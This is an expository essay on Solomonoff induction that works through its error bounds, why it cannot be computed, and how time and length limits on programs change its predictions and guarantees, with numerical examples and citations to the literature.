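# Time-limited Solomonoff induction and what it costs in Bayesian and frequentist guarantees

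## Solomonoff induction and the two arguments for it

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a general method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols already seen. It treats each computer program that could have printed the data so far as a hypothesis about where the data came from. The prediction is a weighted average of what these programs print next, with more weight on shorter programs. Philosophers and computer scientists treat the method as an ideal of inductive reasoning and judge practical methods against it. Nobody can carry it out, because it requires running infinitely many programs, some of which never produce an answer.

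An obvious fix is to count only the programs that answer within a time limit. What we lose by doing this depends on what the unlimited method guarantees and on the assumptions behind those guarantees.

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, such as a weather record with 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a sunny one. Before each bit, the predictor states a probability for 1 and for 0. The bits come from a true source, mu, which may be a program that prints one fixed sequence or a probability distribution over sequences. Anyone who knew mu would predict with its conditional probabilities and could expect to do no better. Mu is usually unknown, and Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* describes the standard Bayesian method for this case, which gives each source in a set of candidates a positive weight and predicts with the weighted average. Solomonoff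 made the set of candidates about as large as computation allows.

### Random programs and the prior M

The definition of the Solomonoff prior uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads its program from left to right, one bit at a time, and writes its output from left to right without ever erasing. A universal monotone machine can imitate any other monotone machine after reading a description of it. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, define this prior, M(x), as the probability that a universal monotone machine's output begins with the string x when the machine reads fair coin flips in place of a program.

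Fair coin flips produce a given L-bit program with probability 2^-L, so a 10-bit program has probability 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with x. The sum excludes any program that extends another already in it, since otherwise the same coin flips would be counted twice.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose the data are 010101. Only programs whose output begins with 010101 still count. A short program that repeats 01 forever keeps its full weight, while a program that prints 010101 and then changes its pattern needs extra bits to specify when the change comes and what follows it, and each extra bit halves its weight. M therefore favours 0 as the next bit. The probabilities of the two continuations can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print 010101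 and then nothing more. A distribution that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

Every program in the sum is deterministic, which looks like a poor start for predicting dice or weather. It does no harm, and the reason lies in how a universal machine works. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, sets it out. The universal machine first reads a code e that describes some machine T and marks its own end. It then hands all further coin flips to T. Once e is in place, T turns random flips into random output, and so defines a probability distribution nu_e over sequences. Grouping the flips by the code they start with gives

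M(x) = sum over all codes e of 2^-length(e) · nu_e(x).

The left side is a sum over deterministic programs, and the right side is a mixture of probability distributions that includes every computable distribution.

A fair coin illustrates the equivalence. Let T be the machine that copies its input to its output, and let its code be c bits long. For any string x of n bits, the program consisting of this code followed by x has weight 2^-(c+n). This equals 2^-c times 2^-n, which is the weight of the copying machine times the probability that a fair coin produces x. The sum is the same whether we treat these as many deterministic programs, each with its own stored table of outcomes, or as the single hypothesis "a fair coin". For a source that is not uniform, a likely string needs fewer stored bits than an unlikely one (about −log2 p bits for a string of probability p), so the weights are again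 proportional to the probabilities. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *solomonoff induction* makes the same point, that storing the noise in the program takes about as many bits as representing uncertainty about it.

The mixture does not determine how much credence each hypothesis deserves. In a version due to Leonid Levin, each distribution nu has the weight 2^-K(nu), where K(nu), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Chernov and colleagues note that this yields the same M up to a constant factor. In an example from Lang, nu is an even blend of nu_0 and nu_1. Giving each of the three a third of the weight then produces exactly the same predictions as giving half to nu_0, half to nu_1 and none to nu.

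### From dominance to a bound on errors

A weighted average of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any single term in it. If a source has weight w in a mixture, the mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that the source gives it. This property, dominance, is all that the main guarantee requires. For M and a computable source mu it reads, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine,

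M(x) ≥ 2^-K(mu) · mu(x) for every string x.

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the factor into a sum:

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 mu(x) + K(mu).

These logarithms measure predictive performance. The log loss on one bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of ten. The probability of a whole string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, so −log2 M(x) is M's total log loss on x. M's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true source by at most the source's description length plus a constant, however long the sequence is.

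Suppose a 100-bit program runs on the universal machine itself and prints one infinite sequence. The source gives that sequence probability 1 and so has no log loss, which means M's total log loss is at most 100 bits. Chernov and colleagues convert this bound into error probabilities. If M gives the correct bit probability p, its error probability at that step is 1 − p, which is at most −ln p. Since 100 bits equal 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3, in natural logarithms, the error probabilities over the whole sequence sum to at most about 69.3. If the program were written for another machine, the bound would also include the length of a translator, which is where the additive constant in the general bound comes from.

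A predictor that must name the next bit names the more probable one, so it errs only when p, the probability it assigned to the actual bit, is 1/2 or less. Each mistake therefore adds at least 1/2 to the total error probability, and the bound on that total allows about 139 mistakes. Hutter gives a tighter bound by an elementary count. Each mistake adds at least one bit of log loss, and the total loss is at most 100 bits, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes.

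For binary sequences, no method can guarantee much less error. For any deterministic guessing rule, there is a sequence that makes its first 100 guesses wrong and then continues with zeros. A program little longer than 100 bits can print this sequence, because it only has to store the first 100 bits.

The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. Chernov and colleagues point out that one cannot usefully say how accurate a predictor as general as M will be at a particular moment, although such statements are routine for simple classes of source. The bound can also be very loose when single symbols carry a lot of information. In their example, every symbol in the sequence is the same picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with 256^3 possible colours. If the picture is patternless, describing it takes 3 · 2^21 bits, so the bound allows about six million errors, although any sensible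 predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Chernov and colleagues prove a second bound, conditional on the symbols already seen, which allows only a constant number of errors after the first picture.

The error bounds also depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine alters every program length by at most a constant, but there is no general limit on how large that constant can be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result of Leike and Hutter that a sufficiently bad choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

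### The frequentist argument

*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives two reasons to think Solomonoff induction is a good method. The first is what it calls a frequentist guarantee. If the program that generates the observations has some finite length N, the predictions will be wrong only a limited number of times and right ever after. The bound just derived proves this and limits the number of wrong predictions to N plus a constant. "Frequentist" here means that the guarantee holds for each program separately, however improbable anyone thinks that program is. An observer cannot tell, however, that the last error has passed.

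The essay describes the assumption as the observable universe being "a big but finite-sized computer". Commenters quickly disputed this. One objected that, as far as anyone knows, no finite program prints the readings of a quantum random number generator. Someone replied that a finite universe makes only finitely many random draws, which a program could store in a table. But that table would be about as long as the record of the draws. N would then grow with the data, and a limit of N errors in N observations allows every prediction to be wrong. Participants in the thread conceded that this interpretation makes the frequentist guarantee worthless.

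Another commenter saved the argument by pointing out that Solomonoff induction requires only that the observations follow some computable probability distribution, which is a much weaker assumption than a deterministic true program. The derivation above supports this, because dominance holds for every computable mu and the step from dominance to log loss does not assume determinism.

For a random source, Solomonoff's result bounds the error in M's probabilities rather than the number of wrong guesses. As Chernov and colleagues state it, if the differences between M's probabilities and the true ones are squared and summed over all time, the expected total is at most K(mu) · ln 2. With a fair coin, M's probability for heads converges to one half, but its guesses continue to be wrong about half the time, as would those of someone who knew the coin was fair. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff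 Prediction* shows that, in general, M makes finitely many errors if a predictor that knows the true probabilities does.

When the informed predictor also keeps making errors, we can count how many more M makes. Hutter shows that M's expected errors exceed the informed predictor's by at most 2S + 2√(E·S), where E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors and S is the summed squared gap. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four and its description takes 100 bits, so S is at most 69.3. Over a million flips, someone who knows the bias always predicts heads and is wrong about 250,000 times. M is expected to make at most about 8,500 more errors. This excess may grow with more flips, but it shrinks towards zero as a share of all errors.

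The commenters also argued over whether this kind of convergence is good enough for betting. One proposed a fair coin and a standing offer that pays 1 point on heads and takes 1.000001 on tails, and suspected that a Solomonoff predictor would accept this slightly losing bet infinitely often. The squared-gap bound rules this out. M accepts only when its probability for heads is too high by at least about 0.00000025, and a finite sum of squares can include only finitely many gaps that large. The number can still be large, since for a source with a 100-bit description the bound on the expected number of such gaps is about 10^15. The suspicion is more plausible if the margin shrinks from flip to flip, because a finite sum of squares does not imply a finite sum of the gaps themselves. But an opponent who tuned the margin to M's current error would have to know M's probabilities, which no computer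 can compute.

A weaker guarantee holds even without assuming a computable source. Dominance holds for each individual string, however it arose, and M dominates every computable predictor as well as every computable source. A comment under cousin_it's post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* (2011) concludes that a computable human cannot beat M's accumulated log score by more than a constant, even in an uncomputable universe that favours the human. LessWrong's *Solomonoff induction* page explains that this is because the mixture contains an exact copy of the human, with a very low starting weight. The guarantee bounds only regret, meaning M's loss minus a rival's, so both could still do badly.

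### The Bayesian argument

In its second argument, *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* tries to derive the prior from the assumption that a reasoner knows some finite program generates the observations. The probability of programs must fall to zero as they get longer, and the exponential is the maximum-entropy curve that does so. The reasoner's real prior over programs must therefore be something like the Solomonoff prior. The essay admits that this is "not a complete answer".

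The first step is sound. No prior can be indifferent over all finite programs, because there are infinitely many program lengths and their probabilities sum to one. For any positive threshold, all but finitely many lengths must therefore have a probability below it.

The second step needs a stronger assumption than the essay gives. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the maximum-entropy rule is to adopt the most even distribution compatible with what one knows. The essay requires only that the probability of a length approach zero as the length goes to infinity. A distribution that makes the lengths from 1 to N equally likely and excludes the rest meets this requirement and has an entropy of log2 N bits. This entropy grows without limit as N increases, so there is no maximum and the rule selects no distribution.

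Also fixing the average length does produce an exponential, but the average determines its rate. A mean length of 2 makes each length half as probable as the one before, while a mean of 10 makes it nine tenths as probable. Knowing only that some finite program exists does not determine the average. There is also an error in moving from lengths to programs. If the probability of a length halves with each extra bit, and the up to 2^L programs of length L share that probability equally, a single program gets about 4^-L, whereas the Solomonoff prior gives it 2^-L. Applying the rule to individual programs restores an exponential in L, but its rate still depends on the assumed average.

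Lang derives the same weights without appealing to entropy. He assumes that the world came from a program whose bits were fair coin flips, which directly gives 2^-L. Assuming that the program was drawn at random is much stronger than assuming only that a program exists, and the draw depends on a choice of universal machine, which Lang finds unnatural. He considers the resulting distribution a useful model but doubts that it literally describes where the world came from.

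The error bounds only partly justify the weights. As one commenter on the essay observed, the mixture works with any nonzero weights. If the true source has weight w, the mixture incurs at most log2(1/w) bits of extra log loss, whatever rule produced w. Weights of the form 2^-K are special because, as Lang reports, no weighting that a computer can approximate from below improves on their bound by more than a constant. But this is the frequentist argument again, and it does not single out M either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that some predictors share M's optimality properties without being Solomonoff priors on any universal machine. The claim that M is what a rational person should believe before seeing any data is therefore less well supported than the claim that M predicts well.

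### Why nobody can run it

One can approximate M(x) from below by running the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, adding each program's weight to the total once it has printed x. Every program that ever prints x is eventually counted, so the total climbs towards M(x). But there is no general way to know when to stop. A program that has printed nothing more for a billion steps may complete x on the next step or may loop for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will finish. The Alignment Forum's *Solomonoff Induction* page says that computing the exact value would require solving the halting problem. Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can move either way while both are still rising.

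The error bound implies that M's predictions are not computable. Suppose an algorithm could compute them to any desired accuracy. One could then write a program that runs this algorithm before each bit and prints a bit to which M assigns a probability of at most 0.6. Such a bit always exists, since the two probabilities sum to no more than one. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M's error probabilities on it would have a finite sum. But each of them would be at least 0.4, which makes the sum infinite, so the algorithm cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out any computable predictor with M's guarantee for all computable sequences.

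According to the essay, running the method would require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a program will ever finish. A commenter added that even with the oracle there would be infinitely many programs to consider, and that a time limit solves both problems. A machine limited to t steps can read at most t bits of its program, so there are only finitely many programs to try, and each one either produces an output within t steps or is discarded.

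## How a time limit changes the prior

A program that computes a single answer meets a time limit by halting in time. A program that predicts an endless sequence never halts, so the limit has to apply to its output. The program counts if it prints the required bits in time, whatever it does afterwards. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a two-line Python program that prints 0 forever. This program is the obvious hypothesis for a record made up entirely of zeros, but requiring programs to halt would exclude it under any time limit.

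### A fixed budget or a growing bound

One option is to run every program for at most T steps. A monotone machine writes at most one bit per step, so no program prints more than T bits. After T bits of data, no program can predict the next bit. With T = 1,000, a predictor that receives one bit per day recording whether it rained would stop making predictions in less than three years.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, use a fixed budget of this kind. To the two obstacles already described, the infinite number of programs and the programs that loop forever, they add a third: an output may be endless. Their computable version puts a bound on each:

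M_{s,L,n}(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p of at most L bits whose output after s steps begins with x.

This holds for strings x of up to n bits, and longer strings get a value of zero. As s, L and n all grow, the value rises to M(x). One can also estimate the value by feeding the machine coin flips, stopping it after s steps, and recording how often the output begins with x. Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted sequences of limited length to train neural networks on, so a fixed endpoint suited them.

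A predictor that runs indefinitely needs a time limit that grows with the data. Let t(n) be the number of steps a program may take to print its first n bits. For a string x of n bits, M_t(x) is the probability that the machine, reading coin flips, prints the first k bits of x within t(k) steps for every k from 1 to n. Computing this takes a finite but enormous amount of work, because the machine can read at most t(n) flips in the time allowed. The time-limited prior rescales the weights to sum to one, which leaves the predictions unchanged because every weight is multiplied by the same number.

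A program can stay within a growing time bound for many bits and then exceed it. Suppose t(n) = 1,000n, and the nth bit of the sequence records whether n is prime. A short program tests each n by trying every smaller number as a divisor, which we assume takes n steps. Its first n bits then take about n²/2 steps, which exceeds the bound once n passes 2,000. A slightly longer program stops at the square root of n, so it needs about (2/3)·n^1.5 steps and stays within the bound until n is about 2.25 million. From bit 2,001, the time-limited prior can therefore use only the longer of the two programs, which starts with less weight. With t(n) = n², both programs stay within the bound for every n.

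### Why the programs also need a length limit

The time limit makes the list of programs finite for each prediction, but no single finite list covers the whole sequence. Under t(n) = 1,000n, the candidates for the first bit include up to 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, and longer programs become eligible as the data grow. If the machine loads the whole program before its clock starts, the time limit does not cap program length.

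A separate limit of L bits on program length makes the list of programs finite. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, which is about two million for L = 20.

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) limits working memory as well as time, and gives all programs the same length and weight. The resulting prior still favors short programs. Suppose every program has L bits. If the machine stops reading after a 6-bit program, it ignores the remaining L−6 bits, so 2^(L−6) of the 2^L possible strings run that same program. Their combined weight is 2^-6, which is also the weight of a 6-bit program in the Solomonoff prior.

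A length bound can remove the fair coin from the hypotheses. The previous section treated the coin as a large family of deterministic programs, each of which stores its own table of outcomes. With L = 1,000, there are fewer than 2^1001 such programs, so they can reproduce at most about one in 500,000 of the possible records of 1,020 flips, and an even smaller fraction of longer records. Bushnaq avoids losing the coin by interpreting a program's output as a probability for the next observation, so that one short program represents the coin. Applying the length bound only to the code e in the mixture form of M, and not to the flips that follow it, has the same effect.

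### Four programs and a deadline

Suppose only four programs fit the data so far. Each program's running time is the number of steps it needs to print the data and one more bit.

| Length | Weight | Running time | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 16/1024 | 1,000,000,000 steps | 1 |
| 8 bits | 4/1024 | 500 steps | 0 |
| 9 bits | 2/1024 | 900 steps | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 200 steps | 0 |

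Without a limit, the weights sum to 23/1024, of which 18/1024 belongs to programs that print 1, so the probability of a 1 is 18/23, or about 0.78. A limit of 1,000 steps removes the 6-bit program. The remaining weights sum to 7/1024, of which only 2/1024 belongs to programs that print 1. The probability of a 1 falls to 2/7, or about 0.29, and the preferred prediction changes from 1 to 0 on the same data.

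A tighter limit of 600 steps also removes the 9-bit program, and the probability of a 1 falls to zero. As the limit rises, the probability jumps to 2/7 at 900 steps, stays there for almost a billion steps and then jumps to 18/23. Someone who tested limits of a thousand, a million and a hundred million steps would get 2/7 each time and might wrongly conclude that the probability had settled.

Whether the limit makes the prediction worse depends on which program is right. If the next bit is 1, the log loss is about 0.35 bits without the limit and 1.81 bits with a limit of 1,000 steps. If the next bit is 0, the limited predictor does better, with a loss of 0.49 bits compared with 2.20 without the limit. The argument for the unlimited prediction depends on the prior, which gives the 6-bit program the highest probability.

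A slow program can also lower the probabilities of both possible next bits. Suppose the 6-bit program printed the existing data in 400 steps and needs the billion steps only for the next bit. Its weight then counts towards M_t(x), but not towards M_t(x0) or M_t(x1). The probability of a 0 is 5/23, the probability of a 1 is 2/23, and the remaining 16/23 goes to neither. Grau-Moya and colleagues remove such gaps by dividing each probability by their sum, which again gives 5/7 and 2/7.

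M has gaps too, from programs that print the data and then nothing more. According to a 2008 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, on Solomonoff's website, the expected sum of these gaps over all time is at most k · ln 2 if the data come from a source with a description of k bits. A time limit adds to the gaps by cutting off programs that would eventually have printed the next bit. The same kind of bound holds if the true source keeps a positive weight in the time-limited mixture, but not necessarily if the limit has removed that source.

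### How much of the prior is lost

The 6-bit program accounts for 1/64 (about 1.6%) of all coin-flip probability, but 16/23 (about 70%) of the weight of the programs that fit the data. Prediction depends on the second figure. As data accumulate, the total weight of the programs that still fit can become extremely small, so a time limit that removes only a millionth of the original prior may remove nearly all of that weight.

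No general method can choose a time limit generous enough to make the loss negligible, and Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, shows why. For a machine whose programs mark their own end, Ω is the probability that the machine halts when it reads coin flips, which equals the sum of 2^-length over all programs that halt. Dividing by Ω turns these weights into a probability distribution, as a commenter on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* points out. If Ω_t is the part of the sum from programs that halt within t steps, a limit of t steps removes the rest, Ω − Ω_t. This tail shrinks to zero as t grows, because every halting program finishes at some finite step.

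No algorithm can compute, for each k, a time t(k) that makes the tail smaller than 2^-k, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. A k-bit program that halted after more than t(k) steps would add 2^-k to the tail by itself, so every k-bit program that halts would have to do so within t(k) steps. We could then find out whether a given k-bit program ever halts by running it for t(k) steps.

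Letting the tail shrink more slowly does not help. If the target for the tail is 1/k, then setting k = 2^m makes the tail smaller than 2^-m, and the same argument applies to programs of m bits. The argument holds for every computable target that shrinks to zero.

For any formal theory that proves only true statements, there is some k with an adequate time limit that the theory cannot prove adequate. Otherwise, the theory could prove, for each k, that some particular time is long enough, and an algorithm could search the theory's proofs until it found that time. That algorithm would compute the function just ruled out.

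Given the first k binary digits of Ω, we could find a time limit after which the programs still to halt have total weight at most 2^-k. We would run all programs in parallel until the total weight of those that had halted reached the number these digits represent. But no algorithm can compute the first k digits of Ω for every k.

The same obstacle applies to programs that print without halting. Neth calls a prior computable if an algorithm can calculate the probability of any string to within 1/k, for any k. If we could compute how long to wait before the missing part of M(x) fell below 1/k, we could run the programs for that long and add up their weights, which would make M computable. M is not computable, so we cannot compute the waiting time.

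A predictor that approximates a mixture well on average can still perform badly on a source with low prior weight. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected extra log loss, averaged over data drawn from the ideal mixture, is at most eta bits. Its extra squared error, averaged over sources by prior weight, is at most a constant times eta, but for a single source of weight w it can be as large as a constant times eta/w.

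The construction starts with a sequence whose opening string has a small probability q under the mixture. After this opening, the altered predictor gives both bits a probability of one half for the next N steps. Elsewhere it copies the mixture. Because the opening has probability q, the change adds at most qN bits of loss on average. If q is one in a million and eta is 0.01, N can be 10,000. On the sequence itself, each altered prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5,000.

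This predictor is not a time-limited prior, and a time limit need not satisfy the theorem's assumption. If only slow programs print some string, the time-limited prior gives that string probability zero, and the average extra log loss is infinite. But the construction shows why a small average loss would not be enough to prove that a limit is harmless.

### Time-bounded complexity

Solomonoff (1964) considered a time limit in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. According to Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, he knew that his scheme depends on an uncomputable quantity and suggested replacing it with what is now called time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts within t steps. It is natural to require halting because x is a complete finite string, not the start of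 an infinite one. As t grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x), the length of the shortest program with no time limit.

Hirahara and Nanashima note that the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit can be longer than the shortest program with no limit by about the length of the string. For any length n and time t, there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so they can't print every n-bit string within t steps. If x is the first string they miss, K^t(x) is at least n. But a slower program can find x by running all the programs shorter than n bits for t steps each. It has to store only n, t and the instructions for the search, so its length grows only with the logarithms of n and t. If n is a million, any program that prints x within t steps needs at least a million bits, while the slower one may need only a few hundred.

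The corresponding prior is the time-bounded universal distribution Q^t, which is the distribution of a universal machine's output when it reads t coin flips and runs for t steps. Q^t(x) is the probability that the output is exactly x, whereas M_t(x) concerns outputs that begin with x. If t is at least a constant multiple of the length of x, Q^t(x) is positive, because a program that stores x has time to print it. Q^t(x) can still be tiny, because at least one of the 2^n strings of n bits has probability at most 2^-n under Q^t, no more than n fair coin flips would give it. A short, slow program can find and print the first such string by the same kind of search.

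Dominance holds only in a weaker form under a time limit. Hirahara and Nanashima consider any program that generates random strings within t steps. They show that the universal distribution, if given more time than the program, gives each string at least 2^-(c·length) times the probability that the program gives it, where c is a constant and length is the program's length. The universal machine needs the extra time to simulate the program, and the amount is polynomial in t (a fixed power such as t², up to constants). For M, by contrast, the only penalty for including a source is its description length.

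For K, which has no time limit, the shortest description of two strings together is as long as the shortest description of the first plus the shortest description of the second given the first, up to a small error. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) warn in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that this property, called symmetry of information, does not hold in general under a time limit.

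Factoring shows how, under a time limit, describing two strings one after the other could take more bits than describing them together. Let x be the n-bit product of two large primes of similar size, and let y be the list of the two primes. A short program can recover y from x if it has unlimited time, but nobody knows a short program that does so quickly. The obvious fast method is to store one of the primes, which takes about n/2 bits, and divide x by it. Describing x and then y this way takes about n bits for the product and n/2 more for the primes. A program that outputs both needs only about n bits, since it can store the two primes and multiply them.

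Suppose a time-limited mixture is conditioned on the product and used to predict what follows. Programs that store the primes, print their product and then print the primes have nearly as much weight as those that store the product. The mixture therefore gives the primes a far higher probability than 2^-(n/2), even though no program in it needs to factor anything. The factoring happens in the search through all the programs, and a time limit on each program does not limit how long that search takes.

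### The choice of machine

Solomonoff's 1964 paper also discussed how much his models depend on the Turing machine that runs the programs. Without a time limit, changing the machine lowers each program's weight by at most a constant factor. With a limit, the change also alters running times, so a program that is just fast enough on one machine may be too slow on another.

Bushnaq quantifies the effect of switching between two machines that both have limits on time and memory. If a program takes t steps and s cells of memory on one machine, the other can run it by simulating the first, using on the order of t · log2 t steps and s cells. If the second machine has enough time and memory, the only other effect is that the length of the simulator adds a constant to the error bound. Bushnaq therefore calls the limited method "somewhat invariant" to the choice of machine.

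The condition matters for programs near the limit. Suppose the constant factor in the simulation time is 1. A program that takes 900 steps on the first machine may then take about 8,800 on the second. If both machines have a limit of 1,000 steps, the guarantee covers only programs that take at most about 140 steps on the first. None of the four programs in the table is that fast. Some might still finish in time if the second machine has a quicker way to do the same computation, but the theorem does not imply that they will. Raising the second machine's limit to 10,000 steps would extend the guarantee to the three fastest programs.

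A program that drops out has zero weight, so no constant factor can make up for its loss. One response is to consider every program that runs in polynomial time. This class is the same on both machines because a polynomial multiplied by a logarithm is still bounded by a larger polynomial. But no single polynomial t(n) covers the whole class, and any particular limit brings back the dependence on the machine.

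Neth argues that this undermines a standard defence of Solomonoff induction, which is that the choice of machine matters little because any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. The convergence theorem requires that the two priors give zero probability to the same events. Unlimited Solomonoff priors meet this requirement because each dominates the other. Computable approximations may not, because every computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable infinite sequence, and the sequences may differ between two approximations.

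If two approximations rule out different things, their disagreement can be permanent. Neth cites a 2018 result of Nielsen and Stewart: if one prior gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under another, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things would restore agreement, but only by excluding some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid.

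Neth's argument shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but it is still possible in many cases. If the true source has positive weight in both time-limited mixtures, both mixtures' predictions converge to the true probabilities and therefore to each other. The choice of machine can have a lasting effect only when the true source has zero weight in at least one of the mixtures.

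## Restating a resource limit as a property of an abstract description

Cutting off slow programs connects a computer's time limit to the prior, which is part of a theory of reasoning. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* treats this as one case of a general principle. When a real agent is short of some resource, we should be able to restate the shortage as a property of an abstract description of what the agent does. In the essay's example, the agent lacks time, so long programs contribute nothing in the abstract description. "Long" has to mean long-running here, since a 6-bit program can need a billion steps while a 1,000-bit program finishes in two thousand.

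The real agent runs each program up to the time limit and adds up the weights of those that print the data in time. The abstract description is of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that has a prior over a set of hypotheses and updates instantly and without error. The time limit appears in this description only as a smaller set of hypotheses than Solomonoff's.

### Where the translation is exact

For this procedure, the two levels agree on every string x, because the procedure's total for x and the reasoner's prior probability of x are both the sum of the weights of the programs that print x within the limit. With the four programs of the previous section and a limit of 1,000 steps, the procedure abandons the 6-bit program and assigns probability 2/7 to a 1. A reasoner who had never considered the 6-bit program would also assign it 2/7.

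A growing bound t(n) complicates this slightly. The slower of the two primality tests meets its deadlines up to bit 2,000 and then misses one, so the set of hypotheses seems to change, which Bayesian updating does not allow. We can keep the set fixed by replacing the program with one that prints the same 2,000 bits and then nothing more. Ordinary updating rules out this shortened program when the next bit arrives.

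The benefit of an exact translation is that theorems about Bayesian mixtures apply to the real procedure without a new proof. Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines a mixture with a limit on both length and time:

xi(x) = sum over all programs rho with length(rho) ≤ l and time(rho) ≤ t of 2^-length(rho) · rho(x).

Each rho computes probabilities, so the fair coin can be a single short hypothesis. Because the mixture is a weighted sum, it dominates every source in the bounded class. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of any such source by at most l bits, by the same argument that gave the bound for M. With l = 20, the excess is at most 20 bits on a record of any length. The description omits the computation the mixture requires, because the ideal reasoner does everything instantly.

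An exact description is easy to get. Any method that gives a probability for each next bit also gives one to every whole string, by multiplying the successive probabilities, so we could call any predictor, however erratic, a Bayesian with a single hypothesis. That description would be useless, because we would have to run the predictor to find out what the hypothesis was. A useful description specifies the hypotheses and their weights in advance.

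### A search that stops when time runs out

Suppose a predictor has 1,000 steps in total for each prediction and runs its programs in a fixed order. Program A runs first and always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. It takes 900 steps before odd-numbered bits and 100 steps before even-numbered ones. Program B runs second, takes 200 steps and is always right. Both programs finish before even-numbered bits, but before odd-numbered bits the predictor runs out of time while running B and must rely on A alone.

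Over 1,000 bits, the predictor incurs at least 500 bits of log loss, one for each odd-numbered bit. No fixed hypothesis class explains this loss. If the class contains A and B with equal weights, the mixture bound limits the total loss to one bit, and if it contains only A, the loss should be 1,000 bits. The mismatch arises because A's running time determines whether the predictor gets B's output, so reserving a fixed number of steps for each program would restore the exact translation.

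The deadline may also be unpredictable. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, analyse an agent that runs several decision procedures in turn and, at the deadline, acts on the best result it has. In their example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the agent knows it has 8 seconds, it should run only the third and score 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the third procedure has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected score of 0.21. Running all three in order gives the agent a result of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, for an expected score of 0.25.

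We can still restate this agent's shortage of time abstractly as a curve of quality against time, averaged over the possible deadlines, but not as a smaller set of hypotheses.

### Sampling programs at random

A predictor can draw programs by coin flips instead of working through a list, and run each for a limited time. The share of draws whose output begins with x equals the time-limited probability of x on average, but a particular sample can be far from this average. In a million draws, a given 10-bit program turns up about 977 times on average and a given 20-bit program about once, with a 39% chance that the 20-bit program doesn't turn up at all. A given 30-bit program is missing from 99.9% of samples of this size.

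If the predictor keeps one sample for the whole sequence, the translation is exact for that sample. The hypotheses are the programs drawn, and the weight of each is its share of the draws. But nobody can list these programs before the draw, and the mixture bound holds only if the sample includes the true source. As data accumulate, the sample also runs out of programs that fit. If the fitting programs have a total weight of one in a billion, a sample of a million draws has only about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them.

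The bound on log loss still fails when the loss is averaged over samples, because a predictor that gives zero probability to what happens has an infinite loss. In Li and Teng's example, a predictor sees m flips of a fair coin and adopts whichever of two hypotheses fits them better, "always 0" or "1 with probability 1/4". With probability 2^-m, all m flips are 0 and it adopts "always 0", which makes its expected loss on the next flip infinite. The average over all samples is then infinite too, however large m is. Squared error cannot become infinite in this way, and Li and Teng prove that, for sequences of a fixed length, the part of it due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows.

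### A trained predictor that approximates the mixture

Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs, so that the trained network replaces the search. Their analysis shows that the training protocol converges to Solomonoff induction in the limit. In their experiments, larger networks predicted better, and large ones performed optimally on variable-order Markov sources, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of preceding symbols.

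An actual network does not reach the limit, and we cannot extract a list of hypotheses from its parameters. A natural abstract description is that it behaves almost like the ideal mixture. Whether the mixture's guarantees still hold for the network depends on how we define "almost".

Li and Teng make this precise. Let xi be the ideal mixture and rho the trained predictor. Their condition, as in the previous section, is an average extra log loss of at most eta bits on data drawn from xi, or in symbols D(xi‖rho) ≤ eta. Let S(mu, rho) be the predictor's expected total squared error on one true source mu. If mu has weight w in the mixture, they prove that

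S(mu, rho) ≤ 1.1 · (log2(1/w) + eta/w),

where 1.1 is the rounded value of a constant. The first term is of the same order as the bound for the ideal mixture. The second is the price of approximation, and since w is about 2^-K(mu), it grows exponentially with the complexity of the source.

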